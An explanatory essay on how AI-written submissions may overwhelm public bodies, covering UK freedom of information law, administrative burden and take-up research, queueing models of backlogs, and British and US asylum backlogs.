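# AI-Enabled Flooding of Government Processes and State Capacity

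## What is the worry about flooding government with AI-written claims?

A freedom of information (FOI) request is a legal demand that a public body disclose records it holds. In the United Kingdom anyone can send one, and the body cannot charge a flat fee for answering. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates FOI law in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its guidance *Charging a fee and cost limits* gives the example of a request to a council for every expense claim its staff made for food or drink between 1995 and 2010. Some of the claims are on paper, stored in boxes in date order with all the other bills. Searching the boxes, which hold at least 10,000 items, would take more than 27 hours at ten seconds an item. The council can refuse, because the law caps the work of finding and extracting information at £450, or 18 hours of staff time at £25 an hour. If the boxes held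 6,000 items, the search would take just under 17 hours and the council would have to do it. Staff would then need more time to decide which parts are exempt and black them out, and that time does not count toward the cap.

People could already write a one-sentence request about expense claims without AI. A chatbot removes what little effort that took and tends to make the request bigger. According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), FOI officers have told the regulator that requests written with AI can be very long and repetitive, cover more ground, and leave the reader unsure what the person wants to know. For example, someone curious about last year's dinner expenses may end up asking for fifteen years of records.

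The same gap between the effort of writing and the effort of answering exists wherever government takes submissions from the public, such as benefit claims, tax refund claims, appeals, lawsuits, complaints and comments on planned rules. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, large language models (programs that produce text on request) have made these submissions very easy to write. Answering them has changed much less, since an official usually still has to read each one, check it and decide. The worry is that governments will receive more submissions than their staff can handle, and will govern worse as a result.

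### What a government could lose

State capacity is political scientists' term for a government's ability to carry out its decisions. The term is loose, and *State capacity*, a post on the political economy blog Broadstreet, recounts an argument over whether scholars have stretched it until it means nothing. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), Hanson and Sigman define it more precisely by starting from what any modern state must be able to do: defend itself, keep order, run a basic administration and raise revenue. They sort the abilities behind those functions into three dimensions. Extractive capacity is the ability to raise revenue, which requires both information about the population and officials who can be trusted with money. Coercive capacity is the ability to protect borders, keep internal order and enforce the law. Administrative capacity is the ability to make policy, deliver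 public services and regulate business.

The worry draws on the sociologist Michael Mann's idea of infrastructural power, the capacity of a state to reach into society and "implement logistically political decisions throughout the realm". Mann contrasted it with despotic power, the range of things a ruling elite can do without negotiating with anyone. A dictator with a lot of despotic power but very little infrastructural power can order anything, but not much happens outside the capital. Flooding affects infrastructural power. Ministers whose offices hold a hundred thousand unread appeals can still decide whatever they like, but their decisions reach people late or never.

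*State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell 2016) defines state capacity as the strength of the causal link between the policies a government adopts and the outcomes it intends. That link depends on the state's resources, the most important of which are revenue, staff and information. A flood of filings strains these resources. Policy and payroll stay the same, but staff spend more of their time reading, and if many filings contain invented facts, the government's information also gets worse.

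Different filings strain different dimensions of state capacity. Refund claims and objections to tax valuations strain extractive capacity, because they tie up the offices that also collect what people owe. Benefit claims strain administrative capacity, and successful ones also add to spending. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, point out that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up (the share of eligible people who actually receive a benefit), so a jump in successful claims would exceed the budget as well as overload the office. Court cases fall partly under coercive capacity, since courts help enforce the law, and partly under administrative capacity when they challenge an official decision, as in Germany's social courts. Consultations, in which an agency invites comments on a draft rule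 or local plan, use up policymaking capacity. Freedom of information requests and complaints mostly take staff away from other work.

Damage to one part of government can spread to others. Hanson and Sigman estimated state capacity for countries around the world from 1960 to 2015 and found its three dimensions strongly related, as one would expect if a state that collects less tax has less to spend on benefit clerks and judges. They also warn against confusing what a state cannot do with what it has chosen not to do. A council with a long FOI backlog may be unable to clear it, or it may have decided that the money is better spent on social care. Only the first is a loss of capacity, though the two look much the same to the person waiting.

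### The duty to respond

In 2023 the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld received so many AI-generated stories that it stopped accepting submissions. It reopened later, when its editors thought they had an adequate way to identify those stories. *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, an essay on Schneier on Security, opens with this episode and describes the same problem in courts, newspapers, academic journals and hiring. A magazine can close submissions and an employer can take down a job advertisement, but a public body often cannot stop accepting claims because it has a duty to respond, meaning a legal obligation to process or answer every valid submission, often by a deadline.

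The ICO treats using AI to write a request like using any other technology, and says a body must respond if the request meets the basic requirements of the Freedom of Information Act. A request that cites nonexistent case law can still be valid. Officials may politely point out the mistake, but they must still deal with the rest of the request.

Regulators enforce the duty to answer requests even against bodies that are plainly short of staff. Bristol City Council proposed a plan that would have taken more than three years to clear its FOI backlog. The ICO responded with an enforcement notice in March 2024, and Bristol appealed and lost. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner exercised discretion correctly in issuing city council with FOI enforcement*, the tribunal accepted in August 2025 that authorities have difficulty allocating scarce resources, but held that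 people still had a statutory right to an answer. Derby City Council also received a notice, after completing on time only 29% of the requests due between January and late July 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer. Miller (2026), in *Freedom of Information in the news*, a weekly round-up by a data journalist, adds Brighton and Hove, with 276 overdue requests. In December Miller noted a reprimand for a public body that had unilaterally "suspended" one requester's rights. None of this is evidence about AI. Bristol's troubles go back to 2023, and some of Derby's unanswered requests to 2022. But these cases do show that a body that falls behind, for whatever reason, cannot solve the problem by leaving requests unanswered.

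An answer does not always close the case, either. A Dr Foley told Tes, a British education magazine, that a school may spend hours on a considered reply to a parent's complaint, and within a day the parent seems to have pasted it into a chatbot and asked how to take the matter further. Foley also sees more parents complaining directly to the schools inspectorate and the teaching regulator, with complaints that AI can produce in minutes. Each of those bodies then has its own case and may write to the school for assurances.

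Public bodies have grounds for refusing some requests besides the cost cap. The ICO says they can consider refusing a request as burdensome, repeated or vexatious when the requester keeps asking for much the same information, intends only to disrupt, or belongs to a group that is using AI to send a high volume of related requests as a campaign. A council can also add together the cost of related requests toward the cap if they are made within 60 working days by one person or by people who seem to be working together. These rules were designed for difficult individuals and organised groups, so they give a council no ground for refusing requests from a thousand unconnected people who each send one reasonable request.

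In consultations the duty is often weaker. Schmitz and colleagues record German and Japanese authorities dismissing consultation responses in batches, and Japanese authorities blocking some submissions by internet address. Removing the duty everywhere would do harm, though. Lindvall and Teorell observe that democratic states are distinguished by a balance between society's power over the state and the state's power over society. Requests, appeals and comments are some of the ordinary ways society exercises its power, and an office that could ignore them would be quicker but harder to hold to account.

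### What counts as flooding

Schmitz and colleagues define flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service that is caused by the public's use of AI and substantially strains the service. A tax office that receives twice as many claims but decides them all on time is not flooded. A backlog caused by a hiring freeze or a recession is not flooding either, however severe it is. It is much harder to check whether AI caused a surge than whether the surge strained the service, because demand for public services changes for many reasons at once, and some of the increases that officials blame on AI began before ChatGPT existed.

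The surge can involve quantitative flooding, in which more requests arrive, qualitative flooding, in which each request takes more work, or both. A body's workload is the number of requests multiplied by the hours each one takes, so if both rise by 50%, the workload is 2.25 times as large.

South Africa's financial ombud, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, shows the qualitative form. Its adjudicators used to read a paragraph and decide whether to investigate. Some complaints now run to 150 or even 200 pages, according to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk*. Dorset Council in England has both forms. Bevins, in *AI complaints 'overwhelming'*, reports 2,400 complaints there in 2025–26, against fewer than 800 five years earlier, and councillors heard that the complaints had also become longer and more complex. The earlier figure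 predates ChatGPT, so the comparison cannot show how much of the rise is due to AI. The difference between the two forms matters when a government chooses a remedy, because a limit on how many requests one person may send does nothing about a 200-page complaint.

AI can also lead people to make requests they had not planned, because a chatbot that cannot find a fact online may suggest an FOI request and draft it. Miller cites an ICO poll in which around 12% of people said they had made a request because an AI tool prompted them to. That figure is hard to take at face value, because 12% of Scotland's adults would be more than half a million people, while Scottish public bodies reported 111,241 requests in 2025–26, according to the Scottish Information Commissioner's *Open Update* (2026). Probably many respondents were thinking of ordinary enquiries, or the poll reached an unusual group. AI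 does prompt some requests, but how many is unknown.

Deliberate flooding means filing a large volume of submissions in order to exhaust or disable a public body. Most of what officials describe is not deliberate flooding. Newport City Council in Wales, for example, speaks of a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints. *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) describes more people relying on AI to help them write to the council. Each resident has their own grievance, and no one is coordinating them.

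Fraud is not deliberate flooding either. Schmitz and colleagues include a Brazilian case in which people sought disability benefit with AI-generated medical certificates, and someone who forges a certificate wants the office to keep working and paying out. So do intermediaries, the firms that file claims for others in return for a share of the proceeds, because they want to win claims as well as file many of them. Only a few of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected involve organised campaigns, such as mass FOI requests or mass challenges to voters' registrations. The legal rules for refusing requests work best against such campaigns, but most of the new volume seems to come from people who have no connection with one another.

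### What might follow

The bleakest view is that the volume of claims will disable institutions. Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, argues that modern governments limit demand by making their processes hard to use, often on purpose. Legal and regulatory routes assume that only a few of the people who could use them will, and Freedman argues that AI destroys this assumption. For example, appeals to the Scottish Information Commissioner, David Hamilton, rose from 593 to 1,084 in a year when requests to public bodies grew by 13%, so the share of requests that ended in an appeal went from roughly 0.6% to 1%. Hamilton says that AI-supported appeals contributed to the rise, and that he cannot provide adequate oversight without more money. He also calls the sum he needs modest, which suggests his office is not close to collapse. Lewis Hammond, one of Schmitz's co-authors, has said that flooding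 could also weaken the oversight of AI itself. If institutions are being disabled, backlogs should keep growing after the surge levels off, and other work should start to go undone.

Others read the same numbers as legitimate demand that had long been suppressed. Dealing with government has always involved learning, paperwork and stress, together called administrative burden, and AI reduces that burden for the people who found it heaviest. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) says that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words, which also helps the agency. The Schneier on Security essay treats this as a matter of power, since the rich have always been able to hire someone to write for them. Local Government Lawyer also describes a gain in access to justice, alongside the strain on public bodies. Hamilton's figures lend some support, since 77% of his decisions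 went wholly or partly the requester's way, although they do not separate appeals written with AI from the rest. The test is whether claims keep succeeding at about the old rate as their number rises. If they do, the extra volume is largely people getting what the law already promised them.

Schmitz and colleagues, who collected 84 suspected cases of flooding, think acute collapse is unlikely because governments can reliably reduce demand by making filing slower, harder or more expensive again, for example through fees, identity checks and in-person appointments. These measures work quickly and need little new infrastructure, but they make government harder to reach and deter poor and vulnerable people more than others. Freedman fears the same outcome, a panicked "extreme demand suppression" that hurts those who most need help. The harm would be easy to miss because a shorter queue looks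 like success and the people who gave up don't appear in the figures.

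## How has the effort of filing held down demand on public services?

Nearly everyone in the United States who qualifies for Social Security, the public pension, receives it. Programmes that must sort the eligible from the ineligible reach a smaller share of the people they are meant for. Estimates of take-up collected in *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) are 75% for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up low wages through the tax system, 50–70% for Medicaid, the health insurance for people on low incomes, and 30–60% for unemployment insurance. The paper attributes the gap to the sorting, because applicants must do much of the work of proving they are eligible.

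### Three costs of applying

Moynihan and colleagues divide administrative burden into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Learning costs are the effort of finding out whether a service exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. In surveys they cite, 43% of people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit were unaware of it, and about half of the eligible people who did not get food stamps (SNAP) believed they did not qualify. A chatbot can lower these costs by explaining the rules in plain language and comparing them with someone's circumstances. Schmitz and colleagues add that an AI agent, which can act as well as write, could monitor for benefits the person has never heard of.

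Compliance costs are the forms, documents and further demands that officials make, and the evidence that they matter is the strongest of the three. Among people not receiving SNAP, 40% mentioned the paperwork and 37% the difficulty of finding time to apply around work or family. In one experiment, offering people help with the application produced almost 80% more applications than telling them they were eligible. AI can already write the letter and suggest answers for the form. An agent could also gather the documents, work through the website and reply before the deadline, but Schmitz and colleagues found little sign of people using agents this way. In 87% of their cases, the AI only wrote text and people did the rest by hand. AI could therefore still remove much of the compliance cost.

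Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the feeling of having to account for one's life to an official. In one survey of people who probably qualified for food stamps, 27% said they would not apply, many because they did not want to depend on handouts or let other shoppers see them using the stamps. An AI agent could spare people some of the stress by waiting on hold, chasing late decisions and dealing with rejection letters, but it could do much less about shame at receiving the benefit. This limit may not greatly affect the number of claims, since Moynihan and colleagues found weaker evidence that psychological costs reduce take-up, though they also note that researchers struggle to separate these costs from the paperwork.

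### When a claim is worth filing

In a simple economic model, these costs affect the number of claims because people file when the benefit they expect, *p* × *V*, is greater than the cost of filing, *c*. Here *p* is the chance of success and *V* is the value of succeeding.

Suppose an appeal takes four hours to write and each person values their time at £12 an hour, so filing costs them £48. One person has a 10% chance of winning £200, worth £20 on average. Another has a 90% chance of winning £40, worth £36. Both amounts are less than £48, so neither person appeals. Then a chatbot cuts the work to ten minutes, or £2 of their time, and both appeal. The office now has one appeal that will probably fail and one that will probably succeed, and it cannot tell which is which until someone reads them. Neither person has any reason to consider the official's time, which may be worth more than the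 £40 the second person could win.

Dividing both sides of the rule by *V* gives *c*/*V*, the lowest chance of success at which a claim is worth making. For the £200 claim, it drops from 24% to 1%. The £40 claim would not have been worth £48 of effort even if it were certain to succeed, but now a 5% chance is enough. Easier filing therefore brings in both claims for larger sums that are unlikely to succeed and sound claims for small ones. The mix depends on how many of each had gone unfiled, which can't be worked out from the rule.

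The effort of filing did not reliably keep out weak claims before sound ones, because people decide whether to file by what they expect to gain, which depends only partly on merit. If the cost of filing fell only to £30, people would file the sound £40 claim but not the one with a 10% chance of £200, which is worth £20 on average. But as the cost fell, a claim with a 10% chance of £400, worth £40 on average, would become worth filing even before the sound claim did.

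People rarely make this calculation. Schmitz and colleagues say that the rule often describes whole populations well but individuals badly, because habit and stigma also affect what a person does. People also misjudge what they stand to gain. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) account for this by multiplying the benefit by 1 + ε, where ε is negative for someone who underestimates it. If a claim has an expected value of £90 and a filing cost of £48, someone who underestimates the benefit by half sees £45 and doesn't file. A chatbot that gave this person an accurate figure would prompt a sound claim without lowering the filing cost. A chatbot that exaggerated the prospects of a hopeless claim would push ε above zero and encourage the person to file it.

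When people have little at stake in a request, a small saving in effort should lead to many more requests. Someone who reports a pothole, for example, gains very little from it personally. Boston launched a phone app for such reports in 2009, and Schmitz and colleagues cite a study that estimated the app increased reports by 33%. According to the City of Boston's *BOS:311 App*, the app's share of all service requests rose from 6% in 2010 to about 28% by 2014. If both figures describe the same period, almost none of the app's reports can have replaced phone calls. Some certainly came from new people, because the app drew in young renters, who had made few reports through the older channels. But the city had also updated the systems behind its telephone hotline in 2008, so I would not credit the whole 33% increase to the app.

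### The case for ordeals

Some economists have argued that the effort of filing can help direct public benefits to the people who need them most. The classic statement of this argument is *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982). In its model, a government wants to give money to the neediest people but cannot observe need directly, so less needy people can pass themselves off as needy. One remedy is an ordeal, a burden that applicants must bear to qualify and that benefits nobody. Eyal and Herlitz, writing about health care, give long waits, travel and form-filling as examples.

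Suppose one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a payment and another only 10. If applying involves an ordeal that takes 11 units from each applicant, the first person still ends up 89 units ahead and applies, while the second would end up one unit worse off and does not. The government has sorted the two without investigating either, and it can spend what it saves on larger payments to the people who do apply. The drawback is that the needy person loses 11 units that no one else gains. Nichols and Zeckhauser suggest that the tedious procedures and even the demeaning tests in many welfare programmes may serve to sort applicants in this way.

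They also state that the argument holds only if the ordeal is a substantially greater burden on impostors than on the people the programme is for. A requirement to do menial work for low pay might meet this condition, since someone with a concealed income gives up much more by doing it than someone with few other options. Queues might meet it too, if an hour is worth more to people with higher wages.

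*Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) shows that Nichols and Zeckhauser's own model gives the opposite result when applying takes mental effort instead of time, because a complicated form is hardest for the people with the least education. Behavioural economists add that poverty uses up attention, so poor people are more likely to miss a form or deadline even when it is well worth their while. Much of the effort in writing an appeal or a legal claim is mental effort of this kind, which chatbots remove most easily. This suggests that at least some of the screening now disappearing was keeping out the wrong people.

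### What happened when the effort changed

The theory leaves the question open, and several studies have tried to settle it by changing the effort of applying and tracking who applied. For *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. They wrote to 35,050 Californians who had filed a tax return for 2009 but had not claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), even after a first reminder. Their unclaimed credits totaled $26 million. The new letter came with a one-page worksheet and a stamped envelope, and people only had to sign and return the worksheet to get the money. The average credit was $511.

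Only 14% of those who got the standard letter claimed, though by the threshold rule nearly everyone should have. A simpler letter or worksheet raised this to 23%, and adding the range of possible benefits to the simpler letter's headline raised it to 31%. Messages meant to reduce stigma made no difference, and neither did telling people how little time the worksheet took. Bhargava and Manoli also surveyed about 3,000 people online, and concluded that the better letters worked by changing beliefs about eligibility and the size of the benefit. Among people with dependents, simplification helped low earners most, so in this case complexity had been keeping out the people an ordeal is supposed to let through.

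Even with the most effective letter, more than two-thirds of the people owed money did not receive it. The people in the trial had already ignored one reminder, so others might respond more. Still, the trial suggests that a chatbot could raise demand more by telling people whether they are owed money than by helping them with the form.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo tested how information and help with applying each affected enrollment in SNAP. They chose about 30,000 people aged 60 or over in Pennsylvania who were on Medicaid, and so probably qualified for SNAP, but did not receive it. A third got neither a letter nor help. Another third got a letter and a reminder postcard saying that they probably qualified, with a number to call. The rest got almost the same letter, but with the number of a charity whose staff filled in the application over the phone, helped collect the documents and dealt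 with later questions. After nine months, 6% of the first group had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only the letter and postcard and 18% of those who were also offered help. Each additional enrollment cost about $60 with the help and $20 with the letter alone.

Applications rose in proportion to enrolment, and about 75% of them succeeded in all three groups, so roughly three times as many people applied with no fall in the quality of claims. This supports the view that AI will mostly release legitimate demand, but the researchers had picked people who were likely to be eligible, which left little room for weak claims to appear. A chatbot open to the public would also help people who are unlikely to be eligible. Lawsuits are a better place to look for weak claims, because almost anyone can start one.

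The same experiment partly supports Nichols and Zeckhauser. The people whom the letters brought in had higher incomes and fewer illnesses than those who enrolled without prompting, as one would expect if the effort of applying had been holding back people with less to gain. But the 70% who never called were needier than those who did. The letters drew in a middle group and left many of the neediest people unenrolled. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's estimates also suggest that needier people underestimate the benefit by more, so whether someone replies to a letter is a poor measure of need.

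Deshpande and Li studied the opposite change, in which applying became harder. The Social Security Administration closed 118 of its field offices, which help people apply for disability benefits but do not decide whether they are disabled enough to qualify. Deshpande and Li compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later. Applications fell by 10% and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%. The chance that an application succeeded therefore dropped by about 7% (0.84 divided by 0.90 is 0.93), whereas it would have risen if the closures had mainly deterred weak claims. The losses were largest among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings, and they lasted at least two years.

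Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at the neighbouring offices, where the average wait grew by 4.8 minutes and processing took 3.4 days longer. They attribute only 4% to longer drives and the rest to other costs of switching offices. This may be the study's most useful result for flooding, because it means that a crowded office becomes an ordeal even if nobody intends it to. If AI-written claims slow an office down, some people will give up, and the closures suggest that many of them will have had valid claims.

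Whether the closures did harm overall depends on who should receive the benefit. By the government's own standard of disability, Deshpande and Li estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times what they saved, a net loss of $1.2 billion. If only people with the most severe conditions deserve support, the benefits of the closures slightly exceed the costs. Ordeals can sometimes direct aid to poorer people. In an Indonesian experiment that Deshpande and Li describe, requiring households to apply in person, instead of enrolling them automatically, kept out richer households more than poorer ones. Applying in person takes time but little skill with forms, which may be why it screened people better than the closures did.

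### Budgets that count on people not claiming

Even if every claim filed with AI were valid, governments would have a problem, because many have never planned to pay everyone who is entitled. *When AI floods government services* (2026), by the Dutch research organisation TNO, argues that public services are built around an expected level of use. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, explicitly bases its budgets on past take-up.

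Unclaimed benefits can add up to large sums. If 60% of eligible people claim a benefit and the rest would receive the same amount on average, full take-up raises spending by two-thirds. Usually the rest would receive less. Bhargava and Manoli estimate that 6.7 million people a year fail to claim the EITC, each missing a typical $1,096, while those who do claim receive an average of $2,185. The unclaimed total is about $7.3 billion, or roughly an eighth of the $58 billion that the programme paid out for 2009, though the estimates come from different years. Just sending better letters to everyone who files a tax return without claiming would add an estimated $503 million a year. Many eligible older people also don't claim SNAP. Only 42% of them were enrolled in 2012, compared with 83% of eligible people of all ages, and the average benefit for older people was about $1,500 a year.

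Some governments have prepared for this. When Wisconsin created BadgerCare, a health insurance programme for low-income families, in 1999, it reserved the power to limit enrolment if it exceeded what the state had budgeted for. A programme that must pay everyone who qualifies cannot do this. Its government has to find the money or ask the legislature for smaller benefits or stricter rules, which Schmitz and colleagues think likely where budgets cannot grow. Hiring more clerks would not help, since faster decisions only bring the payments forward.

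### Is low demand a success or a failure?

Scholars of administrative burden do not consider it good management to hold down demand through the effort of filing. Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, argue that burdens can undermine the goals of the programmes that impose them. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction*, treat burdens as both a source and a consequence of inequality, because the people who most need a service are often the least able to complete the process. On this view, an office with a short queue and a take-up rate of 50% is failing half of the people eligible for its service, and AI only reveals a failure that already existed.

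Moynihan and colleagues also see burden as a way of making policy without announcing it, which they call "hidden politics". A government has to argue openly for cutting eligibility for a benefit, but hardly anyone notices an extra page on the form. Their example is Wisconsin's Medicaid programme, where the amount of paperwork followed each of three governors' views of what public insurance was for. Tommy Thompson and Jim Doyle made applying much easier, with shorter forms, online applications and, under Doyle, a one-time automatic enrolment of people whose records suggested they qualified. Enrolment rose considerably with little public debate. Scott Walker then brought in a processing fee for renewals and a longer wait for people who had missed a premium.

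Moynihan and colleagues accept that many administrative burdens serve legitimate purposes, such as checking that applicants qualify. But they object that governments make applicants do work that governments could often do themselves, using records they already hold.

The argument fits Lindvall and Teorell's definition of state capacity as the strength of the link between a policy and its intended outcome. If a law promises support to everyone below a certain income and half of them never get it, the link is weak, even if the office handles its workload easily. But this holds only where the government meant to keep the promise. Where ministers kept the forms long to hold down spending, low take-up is the outcome they intended, and the failure is more in their honesty with the public than in the state's ability to act.

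The argument is also stronger for benefits than for appeals, lawsuits or requests for information. Benefits have known rules, so researchers can estimate how many people ought to be receiving them, but nobody can say how many people ought to be suing their council. Someone who passes up a 10% chance of £200 because it would take four hours of writing has also lost very little.

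## How does a surge of claims become a lasting backlog, and what do immigration cases show?

More claims, whether sound or weak, mean more work for the officials who decide them. The result can be slightly longer waits or a backlog that lasts for years, depending mostly on how much spare capacity the office had before the surge.

### Why waits grow before an office is full

Suppose one caseworker can close 10 cases a week. Cases arrive at random, and some take longer than others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average turnaround (the time from a case's arrival to its decision) as 1/(10 − arrivals per week) weeks.

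| Cases arriving per week | Share of time the caseworker is busy | Average turnaround | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 weeks | 99 |

In every row, the caseworker can close more cases than arrive. Yet a rise from 8 arrivals a week to 9.9, or 24%, makes the turnaround 20 times as long, because a caseworker with no open cases cannot save idle hours for a busy week. At 8 arrivals a week, there are plenty of quiet spells to catch up. At 9.9 there are almost none, so cases left over from one bad week are still there when the next one comes. At 10 or more, the formula no longer applies, because the queue keeps growing for as long as arrivals stay that high.

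The exact figures assume that cases arrive independently of one another and that there are many short cases and a few very long ones. They are also long-run averages, and an office near its limit can take years to settle into them. Random ups and downs matter much less in an office where a thousand caseworkers share one queue, since somebody is usually free. The backlog there depends mainly on whether more cases arrive each week than the staff can close. Schmitz and colleagues say that many public services run close to capacity because of tight budgets, inefficiency or laws that require low overheads.

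### What one busy year leaves behind

Suppose an office with no backlog can close 10,000 cases a week and receives 9,500. If claims rise by 5%, to 9,975, the office can still keep up. If they rise by 10%, to 10,450, it falls behind by 450 cases a week, or 23,400 over a year. If claims then drop back to 9,500, the office can close 500 backlogged cases a week and will clear the backlog in 47 weeks, almost two years after the surge began.

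Doubling the surge more than doubles the backlog, because spare capacity can absorb only a 5% rise in claims. A 20% rise leaves 72,800 cases at the end of the year, about three times as many as a 10% rise, and clearing those 72,800 cases takes 146 weeks.

Longer cases do more damage than extra ones. If claims rise by 10% and each also takes 15% longer, the office can close only about 8,700 a week, and the year's backlog comes to about 91,200. Because these cases take longer, they contain as much work as 105,000 ordinary ones. Clearing them takes about four years, even if new claims return at once to their old number and length. If the number returns to normal but each claim keeps taking 15% longer, the office never catches up, because it closes 8,700 cases a week and receives 9,500. Any lasting increase in length above about 5.3% would have this effect, even with no extra claims. This is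 a reason to worry about qualitative flooding at least as much as the number of claims.

Offices can also respond by working faster or hiring. Britain's Gender Recognition Panel, which decides applications to change a person's legal gender, had a spike in applications in spring 2025. A year later it was deciding 590 a quarter, more than twice as many as before, while new applications had fallen to 430. Its open cases dropped from 1,500 to 1,100, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). A panel that handles a few hundred applications a quarter can probably double its output with a handful of extra people, which a large office cannot do. New caseworkers also need training, usually from experienced staff who would otherwise be deciding cases.

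### How waiting cases create more work

So far a waiting case has cost the office nothing until someone picks it up. In practice people phone to ask what is happening, change their address, send new documents and complain about the delay. The effect on the backlog can be written as

backlog next week = backlog now + arrivals − 10,000 + *k* × backlog now,

where *k* is the work that one waiting case creates in a week, as a fraction of the work of deciding a case.

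Suppose a decision takes ten hours of staff time and each waiting case takes six minutes a week. Then *k* is 0.01, and every 100 waiting cases use up the time for one decision a week. With the 10% surge, the backlog still grows by 450 in the first week, but by almost 750 in the last week of the year. It ends the year at about 30,500 instead of 23,400. Clearing it takes 95 weeks instead of 47, because at first enquiries use up the time for about 300 of the 500 cases a week by which staff could otherwise reduce the backlog.

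Once 50,000 cases are waiting, enquiries use up all the spare time, and the backlog no longer shrinks when claims return to normal. The 10% surge would reach that threshold after about 75 weeks. The six-minute figure is only an assumption, though, and at three minutes the threshold would be 100,000 cases.

Some waiting cases also disappear because people give up. If 1% of them dropped out each week, that would exactly cancel the extra work in this example. But Deshpande and Li's study of office closures suggests that many of those people would have had valid claims.

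Waiting can also make a case harder to decide, because an asylum claim depends on conditions in the claimant's home country, and these can change while the claim sits in a queue. The share of Syrian claims that Britain granted dropped from 98% to 10%, according to *Asylum claims decline by 21% in year ending June 2026* (2026), a report by the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), a legal information service. Syria's government had fallen in December 2024. Officials now need to look closely at the circumstances of a Syrian who might have been granted asylum quickly two years earlier.

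### The "congested bureaucracy" argument

Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, apply this kind of reasoning to AI and call the result "congested bureaucracy". Once people can use AI to write submissions with almost no effort, each person gains by sending more to be noticed, and this slows the channel for everyone.

They compare this to a congestion game, a model in which people share something that gets worse as more of them use it. A driver who joins a busy road slows everyone else a little but considers only their own journey when deciding whether to drive. People who file claims likewise ignore how much of the official's time they take up.

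Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect agencies to respond to a surge of submissions with "floodgates", such as more complicated forms or paid priority lanes. In the extreme case, agencies may stop answering whole classes of submission. Software that detects AI-written text is a poor alternative because light editing can defeat it, and making it stricter to catch more AI text means rejecting more text that people wrote themselves. Agencies could use AI to sort the submissions, but its errors would then determine who gets heard.

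Better-behaved AI models would not solve this, since every submission can be honest, polite and within the rules. Checking identities would not fully solve it either. Officials have often treated a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer cares and knows the subject, and AI makes that sign unreliable even if each letter comes from a real person.

I find the game more convincing for public consultations than for immigration. In a consultation, a second or third letter might win more attention. An asylum seeker usually has one claim and gains little by filing it twice, so congestion must come from more people claiming, longer claims or more appeals. The argument also depends on official attention being fixed, which is nearly true over a few months but much less so over several years, when governments can hire people and change the rules. Britain and the United States have done both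 in response to their immigration backlogs. Those backlogs mostly had causes other than AI, so they are evidence on whether overload produces lasting queues and "floodgates", but not on whether AI produces the overload.

### When the wait itself is worth having

In the simple model of filing, people file a claim when *p* × *V*, the chance of success times the value of succeeding, exceeds the cost *c*. For some claims, waiting is itself valuable because the claimant can stay in the country, work or keep disputed money until the decision. If each week of waiting is worth *w* and the expected wait is *T* weeks, people file when *p* × *V* + *w* × *T* exceeds *c*.

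Suppose a claim costs £1,000 to file and has a 5% chance of winning something worth £10,000, so it is worth £500 on average. The claimant would not file if decisions were quick. But if each week of waiting is worth £20 to them, filing becomes worthwhile once the expected wait exceeds 25 weeks. If a chatbot cut the cost to £700, the threshold would fall to 10 weeks. Cheap filing and slow decisions therefore reinforce each other, because a long queue attracts weak claims that a short one would not, and those claims lengthen the queue. People with the strongest claims lose most from the delay, since a refugee who would win wants secure status as soon as possible.

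The United States had this problem with asylum in the early 1990s. Applicants could get a work permit within months, while officials took years to decide many claims, and hundreds of thousands piled up. Under a reform that took effect in January 1995, applicants had to wait 150 days before asking for a permit and could not receive one until 180 days had passed. Officials aimed to decide claims within that time, so that they could refuse weak claims before the applicants got permits. They also took the newest claims first, and the government roughly doubled the number of asylum officers. New claims fell by more than half within a couple of years.

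The improvement cannot be credited to the permit rule alone, because the extra officers and the new order of work came at the same time. Congress also tightened asylum law in 1996, including by setting a one-year deadline for applying. The rule also works only if officials decide claims quickly enough. When backlogs returned in the 2010s, many applicants waited more than 180 days for a decision and could get permits under the same rule.

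Taking the newest claims first does not close more cases. It shortens *T* for people who are thinking of filing by making those already in the queue wait longer, sometimes for years.

### Britain's asylum backlog moved into appeals

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, makes the first decision on asylum claims. The number of people waiting for that decision grew from 7,240 at the end of 2010 to 35,855 at the end of 2018, years before ChatGPT was released, and peaked at 175,457 in June 2023. The Home Office's *How many people are in the UK asylum system?* (2026) attributes the later growth to a rise in claims between mid-2021 and mid-2023, when the number of decisions stayed comparatively low.

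Policy then made part of the queue impossible to clear. Under the Illegal Migration Act, officials could not decide many of the claims made on or after 7 March 2023, and decision-making did not fully resume until the last quarter of 2024.

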